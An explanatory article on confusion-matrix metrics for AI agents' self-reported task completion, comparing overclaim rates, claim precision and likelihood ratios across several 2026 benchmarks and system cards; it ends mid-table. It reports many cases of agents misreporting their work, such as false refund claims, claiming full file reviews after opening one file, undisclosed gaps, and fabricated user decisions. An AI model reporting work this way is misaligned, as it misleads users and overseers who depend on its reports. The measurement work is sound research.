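# Confusion-matrix metrics for agents' self-reported task completion

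## The done signal, the checked outcome and the four possible results

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or moving a robot arm. It reads the result of each action and picks the next one until it stops, and then it usually reports how the task went. Confusion-matrix metrics for self-reported completion treat that report as a yes-or-no prediction of success, compare it with the result of an independent check, and count how often the two agree and how often they differ in each direction. In 2026, research groups published counts of this kind for agents that handle customer service, write code, operate a desktop computer or control robots.

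The report matters because it is often the only account of the work that anyone reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who hand over a task and come back later use the report to decide what to accept, and that a second agent resuming the work also depends on it.

### From the instruction to the verdict

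*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's service agent that ended a conversation by reporting that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The database had no record of this.

The whole conversation is one attempt, meaning one run of one agent on one task, from the instruction until the run ends for any reason. The closing message is the done signal, the act or message by which the agent ends the attempt and reports how it went. The agent presented the refund as complete, so this message is a success claim. If the agent had written that it could not issue the refund, the message would have been a declared failure. The database check is the verifier, which is used to determine whether the task was complete without relying on the agent's word.

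Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and a verifier a "grader". It uses "outcome" to mean the final state of the environment, such as whether a reservation exists in the booking database, regardless of what the agent reports at the end of the transcript. The guide also counts the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions, as part of the agent being tested. The same model run in two harnesses is therefore two agents, and each needs its own confusion matrix.

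Done signals come in several forms. The airline agent used ordinary prose, which somebody has to interpret. Agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks that Advani also analysed, write "success" or "fail" into a status field. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of robot manipulation in simulation, agents ended each attempt by calling a function with a written report and a true-or-false success claim. They were instructed to call it either when the task was complete or when they could not proceed. A bare "stop" command carries less information. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) required a report with a status such as success, fail, on, off, open or closed, because an agent sent to find out whether a lamp is on can stop at the right moment and still report the wrong state.

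The comparison means little if the agent learns the verdict before it reports. Chen and colleagues gave their agents no success signals, reasoning that an agent could otherwise report correctly by repeating the environment's confirmation. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), another robot benchmark, also withheld the verdict and let the attempt continue after the robot had reached the goal, so the agent had to decide for itself that it was done.

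### The table and its rates

Two possible reports and two possible verdicts make four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 100 attempts that all end in a report. Real sets also contain attempts that hit a time or step limit before a report, and these fit none of the four cells.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success claim** | Confirmed success claim: 57 | Overclaim: 18 | 75 |
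| **Declared failure** | Underclaim: 3 | Honest failure: 22 | 25 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The airline refund is an overclaim. If the refund had gone through and the agent had told the customer that it could not issue one, that would be an underclaim. "Honest" in "honest failure" means only that the declared failure matches the verdict. Some of the cells have other names in the literature. Advani's "false success" and Bai and colleagues' "illusory completion" are both overclaims. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tests agents that write code for mechanical parts. Its "silent failures" include only overclaims where the part builds and renders as a valid solid.

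Lyu and colleagues published counts for every cell. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the Codex CLI harness, made 75 attempts, of which 54 ended in confirmed success claims, 3 in overclaims, 1 in an underclaim and 14 in honest failures. The remaining 3 ended without a claim.

*S* is the number of confirmed success claims, *O* of overclaims, *U* of underclaims, *H* of honest failures and *N* of all attempts. We can calculate the basic rates from the invented table.

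| Rate | In words | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Verified successes out of all attempts | (*S* + *U*) / *N* | 60/100 = 60% |
| Claim rate | Success claims out of all attempts | (*S* + *O*) / *N* | 75/100 = 75% |
| Overclaim rate | Overclaims out of verified failures | *O* / (*O* + *H*) | 18/40 = 45% |
| Joint overclaim rate | Overclaims out of all attempts | *O* / *N* | 18/100 = 18% |
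| Claim precision | Confirmed claims out of success claims | *S* / (*S* + *O*) | 57/75 = 76% |
| Accuracy of declared failures | Honest failures out of declared failures | *H* / (*U* + *H*) | 22/25 = 88% |
| Underclaim rate | Underclaims out of verified successes | *U* / (*S* + *U*) | 3/60 = 5% |

Claim-conditioned accuracy is the share of one kind of report that the verifier confirms. Its two forms are claim precision, which covers reports of success, and the accuracy of declared failures, which covers reports of failure. The underclaim rate includes only some of the cases people would call giving up wrongly. If an agent abandons a task it could have finished and reports that it did not finish, the result counts as an honest failure, and the four counts don't distinguish it from a failure on an impossible task.

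The same 18 overclaims appear as 45% of failures, 18% of attempts and, as the complement of claim precision, 24% of success claims. Conditional probabilities keep these figures apart. Let *pass* stand for a verified success and *d* for a success claim, and read the upright bar as "given". Rodrigues and colleagues write the claim rate as Pr[*d*] and claim precision as Pr[*pass* | *d*]. In the same notation the overclaim rate is Pr[*d* | not *pass*], and the joint overclaim rate is Pr[*d* and not *pass*], which one can reach by two routes:

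Pr[*d* and not *pass*] = Pr[*d* | not *pass*] × Pr[not *pass*] = 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18

Pr[*d* and not *pass*] = Pr[not *pass* | *d*] × Pr[*d*] = 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18

The first route uses the failure rate, and the second uses the claim rate. If a paper reports only one of the three overclaim figures, readers can't calculate the others without at least one of these rates.

The confusion matrix reduces a report to a single yes or no. Yang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory held 10. The files existed and the agent had committed them, so a verifier that looks for the files would confirm the success claim, and the table would not show the wrong number.

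### Where the classifier analogy holds

A confusion matrix is the standard table for judging a classifier, a rule that assigns items to classes. It counts items by their true class and the class the rule predicted, showing which classes the rule confuses. For a spam filter, the four cells count spam marked as spam (true positives), good mail marked as spam (false positives), spam let through (false negatives) and good mail let through (true negatives).

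For a fixed set of finished attempts, self-reports fit a confusion matrix exactly. The verdict is the true class, the report is the predicted class, and "success" is the positive class. Confirmed success claims are true positives, overclaims are false positives, underclaims are false negatives, and honest failures are true negatives. The overclaim rate is therefore the false-positive rate, and claim precision is precision. Recall is the share of verified successes that the agent claims, which is 57 of 60, or 95%. The success rate is the prevalence, or share of positives, and claim precision depends on it just as the precision of a medical test depends on how common the disease is.

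A filter that marks every message as spam has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, so its marks carry no information. The same is true of an agent that always reports success. Advani excluded two AppWorld agent designs from the analysis because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result.

### Where it strains

An agent produces the outcome it reports on, so changing the agent can change both the verdicts and the claims at once. A spam filter, by contrast, doesn't affect whether a message is spam.

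Suppose the agent in the invented table learns to repair the faults it notices, which turns 20 of its 22 honest failures into confirmed successes. It still makes 18 overclaims, but its total failures fall from 40 to 20, so its overclaim rate doubles from 45% to 90%. The rate rises because the agent has fixed most of the failures it could notice, leaving mainly those it could not.

Bai and colleagues found that the overclaim rate, the share of failures that end in a success claim, can rise while the number of overclaims falls. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on the same robot tasks with different ways of issuing commands, making 90 attempts with each. When each reply from the model could order only one action, 57.8% of attempts succeeded, and 27 of the 38 failures (71.1%) ended in a success claim. When the agent could write short programs that combined actions with observations, 75.6%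 of attempts succeeded, and 19 of the 22 failures (86.4%) ended in a success claim. The rate may have risen because the agent noticed and repaired some faults, but that is a guess.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, an agent can postpone its prediction and keep working. This can be a mistake, as when the agents Chen and colleagues describe switch on the lamp as instructed, fail to recognise that the task is complete and keep moving around the house. But designers sometimes want the agent to wait. In one arrangement that Rodrigues and colleagues tested, the harness ran the agent's code and returned measurements of the resulting part, without the target values or a verdict. If the agent declared itself done while submitting new code, the harness did not accept the claim until the agent had seen measurements for that code. Rodrigues and colleagues compared this rule with an older one that lacked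 the requirement, using the same feedback and the same four models, with 156 attempts under each rule. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5 and claim precision rose from 68% to 96%. The rates therefore depend on the rule for ending attempts as well as the model, so results under one rule are weak evidence about the same model under another.

### False claims and lies

An overclaim is a success claim that the verifier contradicts, but it is not necessarily a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. The two-by-two table records neither belief nor intent, so the overclaim cell can include both lies and honest mistakes.

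At one extreme, the agent itself is deceived. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers tampered with the web pages and network responses that agents received. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order status. This was an overclaim, although the evidence the agent had seen indicated that the return had gone through.

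The agent often already has evidence against its claim. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge the last camera images from attempts that agents had falsely claimed were successful. For the Codex agent, the judge was the same underlying model without the preceding history, and it recognised 80.9% of the false claims as failures. The agent had made 92.1% of its false claims without taking another look. This suggests carelessness more than concealment, though the agent's failure to use the evidence does not establish what it believed.

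Two papers describe harder cases. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of coding models in different harnesses, reviews 35 final reports from failed runs, all of which stated that the agent had verified each requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks but attributed it to something outside the deliverable, such as a defect in its test setup. The grader then failed the item the agent had dismissed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) quotes a desktop agent that wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" but then ended the run with the action for a completed task. This comes closest to an agent stating something it did not believe, but the agent wrote the sentence during the run and may have changed its assessment before the end. *CURA* reports no evidence of strategic deception in its data, but it did not study agents that try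 to evade a monitor.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses as true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot. Overclaim rates avoid this problem because they require only the agent's report and the checked outcome. A customer waiting for $686 is still without the money whether the agent lied or failed to check, but a developer trying to fix the agent would want to know which happened.

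### A claim and a stated probability

A yes-or-no claim also differs from a stated probability of success. Rodrigues and colleagues collected both by having the agent report that it was done and add a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the pass rate, so that about 90% of attempts with a confidence of 0.9 pass. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of attempts that passed, across groups of attempts with similar confidence. Agents that wrote their code in one go, without seeing any measurements, had an error of 0.32 across the four models. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an average confidence of 0.99 and passed 36% of its attempts.

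A bare claim has no such scale. Claim precision of 76% does not by itself make an agent miscalibrated, because nobody has fixed how sure an agent must be before it may claim success. When an agent states its confidence, the user can set that threshold. Accepting only reports with *c* of at least 0.9 gives one two-by-two table and accepting only those above 0.99 gives another, so the same set of attempts can produce a range of overclaim rates. When an agent makes only yes-or-no claims, it has already chosen the threshold, and the user sees one table.

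## How often failed attempts are reported as successes

Papers and system cards use "overclaim rate", or similar terms such as "false-success rate", for three different fractions: overclaims divided by verified failures, by success claims, or by all attempts.

### Who needs which denominator

The share of verified failures that agents report as successes matters most to a team that relies on agents to report their own failures. If a company's staff review only the attempts that an agent reports as failed, an overclaim rate of 45% means they never see 45 of every 100 failures. The rate is also useful to researchers who want to know how agents behave after the work has gone wrong, because it excludes successful attempts.

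A customer who reads that a refund went through knows only that the agent claimed success. To decide how far to trust that claim, the customer needs to know what share of the agent's success claims are false.

The joint overclaim rate, the share of all attempts that fail but are reported as successes, is useful to whoever runs the service and deals with the mistakes. With 10,000 conversations a month and a joint rate of 18%, the operator should expect about 1,800 falsely closed cases. But the joint rate is a poor measure of candour because it also depends on how often the agent fails. An agent that fails 2% of the time and never admits it has a joint rate of 2%, while one that fails half the time and admits 90% of its failures has a joint rate of 5%.

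### Customer service

Advani took 9,876 customer-service attempts by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent working for an airline, a shop or a telecom company talks to a simulated customer and changes records through software tools. A program then checks whether the final records match those the task calls for. Of the attempts, 1,730 failed, and Advani labelled 616 of these as false successes (35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all attempts).

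The two percentages are so far apart because only 17.5% of attempts failed, and only a failed attempt can be an overclaim. Anyone who took 35.6% for the share of customers misled would overestimate the problem almost sixfold. The 6.2% alone doesn't show that the agents reported more than a third of their failures as finished work.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases from two lists. The first contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set", and the second contained admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Advani counted a message as a false success if it matched only the first list and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. There were 753 honest failures, and another 361 messages were ambiguous because they matched both lists or neither.

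Advani's denominator includes the ambiguous messages, so the published overclaim rate of 35.6% is the lowest these labels allow. Excluding those messages would raise the rate to 45.0% (616 of 1,369), and counting them all as success claims would raise it to 56.5%. Not all of the 753 honest failures are admissions, because the second list includes the question "shall I proceed", and an agent that stops there has neither claimed success nor declared failure.

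The three businesses differ much more than that. False successes made up 45% of failures at the airline and 48% at the shop, but only 3% at the telecom company. At the airline and the shop, only the agent can change the records, whereas the simulated telecom customer can check the current state independently. Advani suggests this check may discourage false claims, but only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes.

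About one attempt in ten ended in a false success at the airline and the shop, compared with 15 in 4,050 at the telecom company. The airline's overclaim rate is about 13 times the telecom company's. Its joint rate, the share of all attempts that ended in a false success, is about 26 times as high because airline attempts also failed twice as often.

The share of failures presented as successes ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was 30–35% for Anthropic's two models and 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the reasoning behind its false successes, Advani found arguments that the requested action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Results from one model can't show that reasoning causes overclaims, and Advani concludes only that it does not reliably prevent them.

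This sixfold spread covers only failed attempts, so a customer might not notice it. If, hypothetically, GPT-5.2 failed 30% of its attempts and the Qwen model failed 5%, each would make about four false claims of success per 100 attempts.

### File reviews

In the tau2-bench study an attempt fails because the records end up wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked instead at work that an agent reports but has not done. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. There are five collections:

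- the code of a billing service, for a security audit (100 files)
- an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a payments service awaiting release (221 files)
- a set of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a software team's backlog (519 files)

Each collection fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the test, so a lack of room can't explain why an agent using one of these models skips files. The prompts do not pressure the agent to cheat, and they include a request to report how it scoped the review.

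The verifier checks the transcript, the full record of the agent's actions and tool outputs. Smyth and colleagues listed the lines unique to each file in the collection and counted a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the tool output. Seeing the file's name in a directory listing was not enough. A run was complete if the agent and any subagents together opened every file.

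This test is lenient because seeing one line of a file is enough to credit the whole file. An agent that glanced at every file and claimed to have read them all in full therefore does not count as overclaiming. In 17.8% of the complete runs, the agents had seen less than half of the lines.

For incomplete runs, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of unopened files and chose one of three labels:

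- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything. Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave that number and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its review.
- **Explicit overclaim:** the agent claimed a full reading that had not happened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.
- **Omission:** the agent made no such claim but did not disclose the gap either. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them and did not mention the rest.

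Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, with 20 runs per collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. The denominator in the last two columns of this table is the number of these incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs | Complete | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Explicit overclaims, % of incomplete | With omissions, % of incomplete |
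|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 56.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 34.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 57.6 | 94.9 |
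| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 62.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 52.8 | 80.4 |

### How the ranking reverses

Claude Fable 5 made explicit overclaims in 39 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 44, so by the joint rate Fable does slightly better. But Fable also finished more reviews. Its 39 overclaims came from 53 incomplete runs, while luna's 44 came from 78. By the overclaim rate, Fable does worse, at 73.6% against 56.4%. Multiplying each overclaim rate by the share of incomplete runs gives back the joint rates:

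Fable: 0.736 × 0.53 = 0.39

luna: 0.564 × 0.78 = 0.44

Which agent is better depends on what the user wants to avoid. Someone who commissions 100 reviews and checks none will receive fewer false assurances from Fable, but when a review is known to be incomplete, luna's report is less likely to contain an explicit false claim. With 100 runs per model, a difference of 39 versus 44 could easily arise by chance, so the example illustrates the arithmetic better than it shows how these two models differ.

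Counting omissions as well as explicit overclaims changes the order again. Fable had one omission and luna had 31, which brings Fable to 40 of 53 incomplete runs (75.5%) and luna to 75 of 78 (96.2%). Luna is also worse per run, at 75 against 40. Grok-4.6 moves even further, from by far the lowest rate of explicit overclaims (9.8%) to about the same rate as Fable once its 54 omissions are counted. Claude Opus 5 has the fifth-highest rate of explicit overclaims but the lowest rate when omissions are included, because it had none.

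An omission belongs in the overclaim cell if handing over a finished brief counts as claiming that the review is done. If a success claim requires the agent to state that it read everything, an omission without that statement counts as an incomplete run without a success claim.

The prompt is a reason to count omissions, because the agent was asked how it scoped the review and left out the most important part. But a report can omit something without containing a false sentence, and an experienced reviewer might sensibly search for likely problems without opening every file. Smyth and colleagues publish both figures and call explicit overclaims and omissions together "misleading".

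The files also contained planted defects, and the share that agents missed gives some idea of what the user loses. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects in complete runs, 42.0% in runs with an omission and 58.2% in runs with an explicit overclaim. The tasks and models differ between these groups, so the figures do not isolate the effect of an undisclosed gap. Agents missed the most defects, 76.8%, in runs with an admission, but the users in those runs knew that the review was partial.

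The joint rates also reflect how hard Smyth and colleagues made the tasks. They used large collections with evidence spread across several files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they tuned the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Overall, their agents explicitly overclaimed in 52.8% of failures, about one and a half times Advani's 35.6%. Their joint rate of 35.9% is almost six times Advani's 6.2%, mostly because their agents failed 67.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% in Advani's study. A user with easier files should expect fewer false assurances per review, even if the agent is no more candid about its gaps.

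### Claims on successful attempts

Both studies classify agents' claims only where the work failed or was incomplete, which is enough for counting overclaims because a successful attempt can't contain one. Advani did not sort the closing messages of the 8,146 successful attempts into claims and admissions. Smyth and colleagues labelled the 366 complete runs automatically, without asking the judge what the agents had claimed.

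Each study reports both cells of the two-by-two table for verified failures but gives only a total for verified successes, which combines confirmed success claims with underclaims. Neither study can therefore show how often an agent reports failure after completing the task, or what share of its success claims are true.

The totals set an upper limit on claim precision. If every successful tau2-bench attempt had ended in a success claim, 616 of the 8,762 claims (7.0%) would have been false. If fewer successful attempts had ended in one, the false share would have been higher, so claim precision can't exceed 93.0%. By the same reasoning, claim precision in OverclaimBench can't exceed 54.7% for Fable (47 of 86) or 33.3% for luna (22 of 66).

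The ceilings don't show which agent's claims are more reliable. If Fable had claimed full coverage in only 15 of its 47 complete runs, its precision would be 28%, below luna's ceiling. An agent can achieve full coverage without claiming it. In one security audit, luna read every line of all 100 files, but its report described the areas it had covered without saying that it had read everything.

### System cards

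Developers publish system cards with their models to describe safety tests and known faults. The 2026 cards often give rates over traffic, meaning everything a model was asked to do, because nobody has checked whether each ordinary task succeeded.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes two estimates of this kind. Both use what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations taken from real use and a grader checks the continuations for misbehaviour. For ChatGPT, OpenAI reports incidence per 100,000 and predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent work completion about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

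This measure is closest to a joint overclaim rate, but its denominator includes conversations with no task to complete. The predicted fall could mean that the new model admits more of its failures or that it fails less. OpenAI also tested several kinds of behaviour at a loose significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

OpenAI replayed partial coding sessions from its own staff, and a monitor rated the severity of the model's final turn from 0 to 4. The published chart shows only severity 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says overclaiming success is mostly low in severity, so most overclaims fall outside the chart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the longest bar as 0.00251, or about 0.25% of coding tasks. This figure does not measure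 the share of failed tasks that the model reported as done.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses tasks as the denominator. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the comparison does not show whether Astra made half as many overclaims.

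Low rates of overclaiming in ordinary traffic are compatible with the high rates in OverclaimBench. The benchmark uses long tasks, which GPT-5.6 Sol often left unfinished, and the model explicitly overclaimed in 57.6% of its incomplete reviews. Ordinary traffic includes short, easy requests, so the same behaviour can appear in only a small fraction of all conversations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", as Smyth and colleagues note. How comparable this score is to Advani's depends on the test tasks. If the tasks were impossible, every attempt would fail, so the share of all attempts with a false claim would equal the share of failed attempts with one. On tasks the model usually completes, the two shares could differ widely.

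Anthropic measures some other behaviour per completion instead of per attempt. A completion is one model response, and an agent may need hundreds for a single attempt. In a system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a group of actions, including work with checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If an attempt takes 200 completions and ends in one false claim, the rate is 100% per attempt and 0.5% per completion.

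### Real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model checked each transcript for "overselling", where the agent gives the user a more favourable impression of the work than the evidence supports. It flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 in-house sessions.

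The study's headline figure of "around 2%" covers only severe cases, meaning those that were flagrant or had serious consequences. Transluce found overselling of any severity in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of the in-house ones. In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received only empty answers. It then committed a file of product decisions that the user had never made.

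Neither the 1.8% nor the 34.7% is strictly a joint overclaim rate, because Transluce judged individual statements and not whether the task succeeded. It told the judge to count misleading claims about side issues even if the agent completed the main request, and to count claims that the agent later corrected. In one example, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page without logging in. The link may well have been there, so in a two-by-two table for the whole task, that session could be a confirmed success claim.

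The number of failed sessions is also unknown. If every severe case came from a failed session, severe cases would make up 18% of failed sessions at a 10% failure rate, and 3.6% at a 50% failure rate. The 1.8% is therefore compatible both with agents that rarely misreport failures and with agents that seldom fail but often misreport the failures they have.

Some figures from real sessions use other denominators. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, meaning occasions when something had visibly gone wrong between the developer and the agent. Because the denominator is these episodes, the percentage would rise if agents became better at following instructions and their reports stayed the same.

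Transluce also breaks its results down by model but warns against using them as a ranking, because developers did not assign work to the models at random. Overselling appeared in 62.2% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku may have misreported a larger share of its failures, or its users may have given it tasks at which it failed more often. Transluce proposes giving each agent the same tasks to distinguish between these explanations.

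## How often a success claim is right

Claim precision is the share of an agent's success claims that the verifier confirms. It measures how likely the work is to be sound when the agent reports "done", and Rodrigues and colleagues describe it as the quantity "a user experiences".

Claim-conditioned accuracy also covers declared failures. When an agent writes "I could not finish", the user needs to know how often such reports are correct to decide whether to look for finished work before starting again.

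### Deriving precision from the other rates

Bayes' rule turns the probability of a report given an outcome into the probability of the outcome given the report. Here it needs three rates: the success rate *p*, the share of successes that the agent claims *r* (its recall), and the overclaim rate *f*. Out of *N* attempts, *pN* succeed, and the agent claims *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* fail, and the agent claims *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the confirmed claims by all claims cancels *N*:

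Pr[*pass* | *d*] = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For the invented agent with 18 overclaims in 100 attempts, *p* is 0.60, *r* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.45:

Pr[*pass* | *d*] = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.18) = 0.76

If the same agent moved to harder tasks, succeeded at 20% of them and kept its reporting habits, its precision would fall to 35%.

An agent that claims success on every attempt has *r* = *f* = 1. The formula then reduces to *p* / (*p* + 1 − *p*) = *p*, so the agent's precision equals its success rate. The same happens whenever *r* and *f* are equal, for example if the agent tosses a coin to choose its report. In these cases, someone who already knows the agent's success rate learns nothing more from its claim.

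Rodrigues and colleagues tested agents that write code for mechanical parts. Agents that wrote the code in one go, without running it, claimed success on 153 of 156 attempts. Of the 156 parts, 100 passed, including 98 that the agents had claimed as successes. Because the agents claimed success almost every time, their claim precision matched their success rate, at 64.1%. They never saw the parts they had made, so they had little to base a report on.

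The two AppWorld agent designs that Advani excluded wrote "success" 1,503 and 1,099 times and never wrote "fail", but they stopped without writing any status in 837 and 1,241 attempts. Their precision therefore equals their success rate among the attempts that reached a report, not necessarily their success rate across all attempts. If most of the attempts without a report failed, a report would still be some evidence of success.

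### Two agents on the same 361 tasks

Kumar and colleagues compared a strong and a weak agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. Most of the tasks would take a person only a few minutes, according to a review by the research group Epoch AI. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the machine has reached the target state.

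The stronger agent is a pipeline with three stages, all using the model qwen3.7-plus. A gate inspects the machine and rejects tasks it classifies as impossible, a planner sets milestones, and an executor carries them out in up to 100 steps. The executor can end the attempt by calling "done" or "fail", and the pipeline accepts a "done" without checking it. The weaker agent is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It had the same tasks, machines and step limit. Kumar and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if it scored at least 0.99 out of 1, so attempts that earned only partial credit counted as failures.

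| | qwen3.7-plus pipeline | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 361 | 361 |
| Verified successes | 290 | 113 |
| Success claims | 331 | 214 |
| Confirmed success claims | 267 | 96 |
| Overclaims | 64 | 118 |
| Successes without a success claim | 23 | 17 |
| Failures without a success claim | 7 | 130 |
| Success rate | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Share of successes claimed | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| Overclaim rate | 90.1% | 47.6% |
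| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |

A report of "done" is much more reliable from the stronger agent, whose claims are right four times out of five, than from the weaker agent, whose claims are wrong more often than right. Yet the stronger agent has almost twice the overclaim rate. It claimed success on 64 of its 71 failures, while the weaker agent did so on 118 of its 248. The stronger agent still made fewer false claims because it failed much less often.

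High precision can mostly reflect a high success rate. A user who accepted all of the stronger agent's work without reading any reports would get sound work 80.3% of the time. Accepting only the attempts that ended in a success claim would raise this to 80.7%. For the weaker agent, accepting only claimed successes would raise it from 31.3% to 44.9%.

The same pattern holds for attempts without a success claim. The stronger agent passed 23 of 30 such attempts (77%), so a missing claim was weak evidence of failure. The weaker agent passed only 17 of 147 (12%), so a user could sensibly discard all 147.

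### Lift and the likelihood ratio

Lift is claim precision divided by the success rate. A lift of 1 means the attempts an agent claims as successes succeed no more often than its attempts in general. The stronger agent's lift is 1.004 and the weaker agent's is 1.43.

Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1/*p*, where *p* is the agent's success rate. This limit is 1.24 for the stronger agent and 3.19 for the weaker one. Even perfect reports from an agent that usually succeeds would therefore have a low lift.

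The likelihood ratio, *r* / *f*, avoids this ceiling. It gives how many times more likely the agent is to claim success after a success than after a failure. A ratio of 1 means the claim carries no information, and a ratio below 1 would make a success claim a bad sign. The ratio converts the odds of success before reading the report into the odds afterwards:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *r* / *f* = Pr[*pass* | *d*] / Pr[not *pass* | *d*]

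For the stronger agent, the odds of success before the report are 290 to 71, or 4.08 to 1. Multiplying them by its likelihood ratio, 0.921 / 0.901 = 1.02, gives 4.17 to 1, which matches the 267 confirmed claims and 64 false ones. For the weaker agent, the likelihood ratio is 1.79, and the odds rise from 0.46 to 1 before the report to 0.81 to 1 after it.

Only 30 attempts lack a success claim, so chance could easily account for the difference between 1.02 and 1. Leaving out the 27 impossible tasks, 20 of which the gate correctly refused, raises the ratio only to 1.11. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, so the checker may have wrongly marked some of the 64 claims as false.

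An agent with a high success rate can still have a likelihood ratio well above 1. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involved translating a textbook proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of them, a success rate of 82.4%, about the same as the stronger desktop agent's. It claimed success on all 281 tasks it solved and on 2 of the 60 it failed, so its likelihood ratio is 30.

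The table below compares these results with others from Rodrigues and colleagues and from Advani. The AppWorld row covers only the two designs that sometimes reported failure, and only the attempts in which they wrote a status. Of their 2,014 claims of success, 1,425 were false.

| Agents | Success rate | Claim precision | Lift | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical parts, code written in one go | 64.1% | 64.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
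| Desktop tasks, qwen3.7-plus pipeline | 80.3% | 80.7% | 1.00 | 1.02 |
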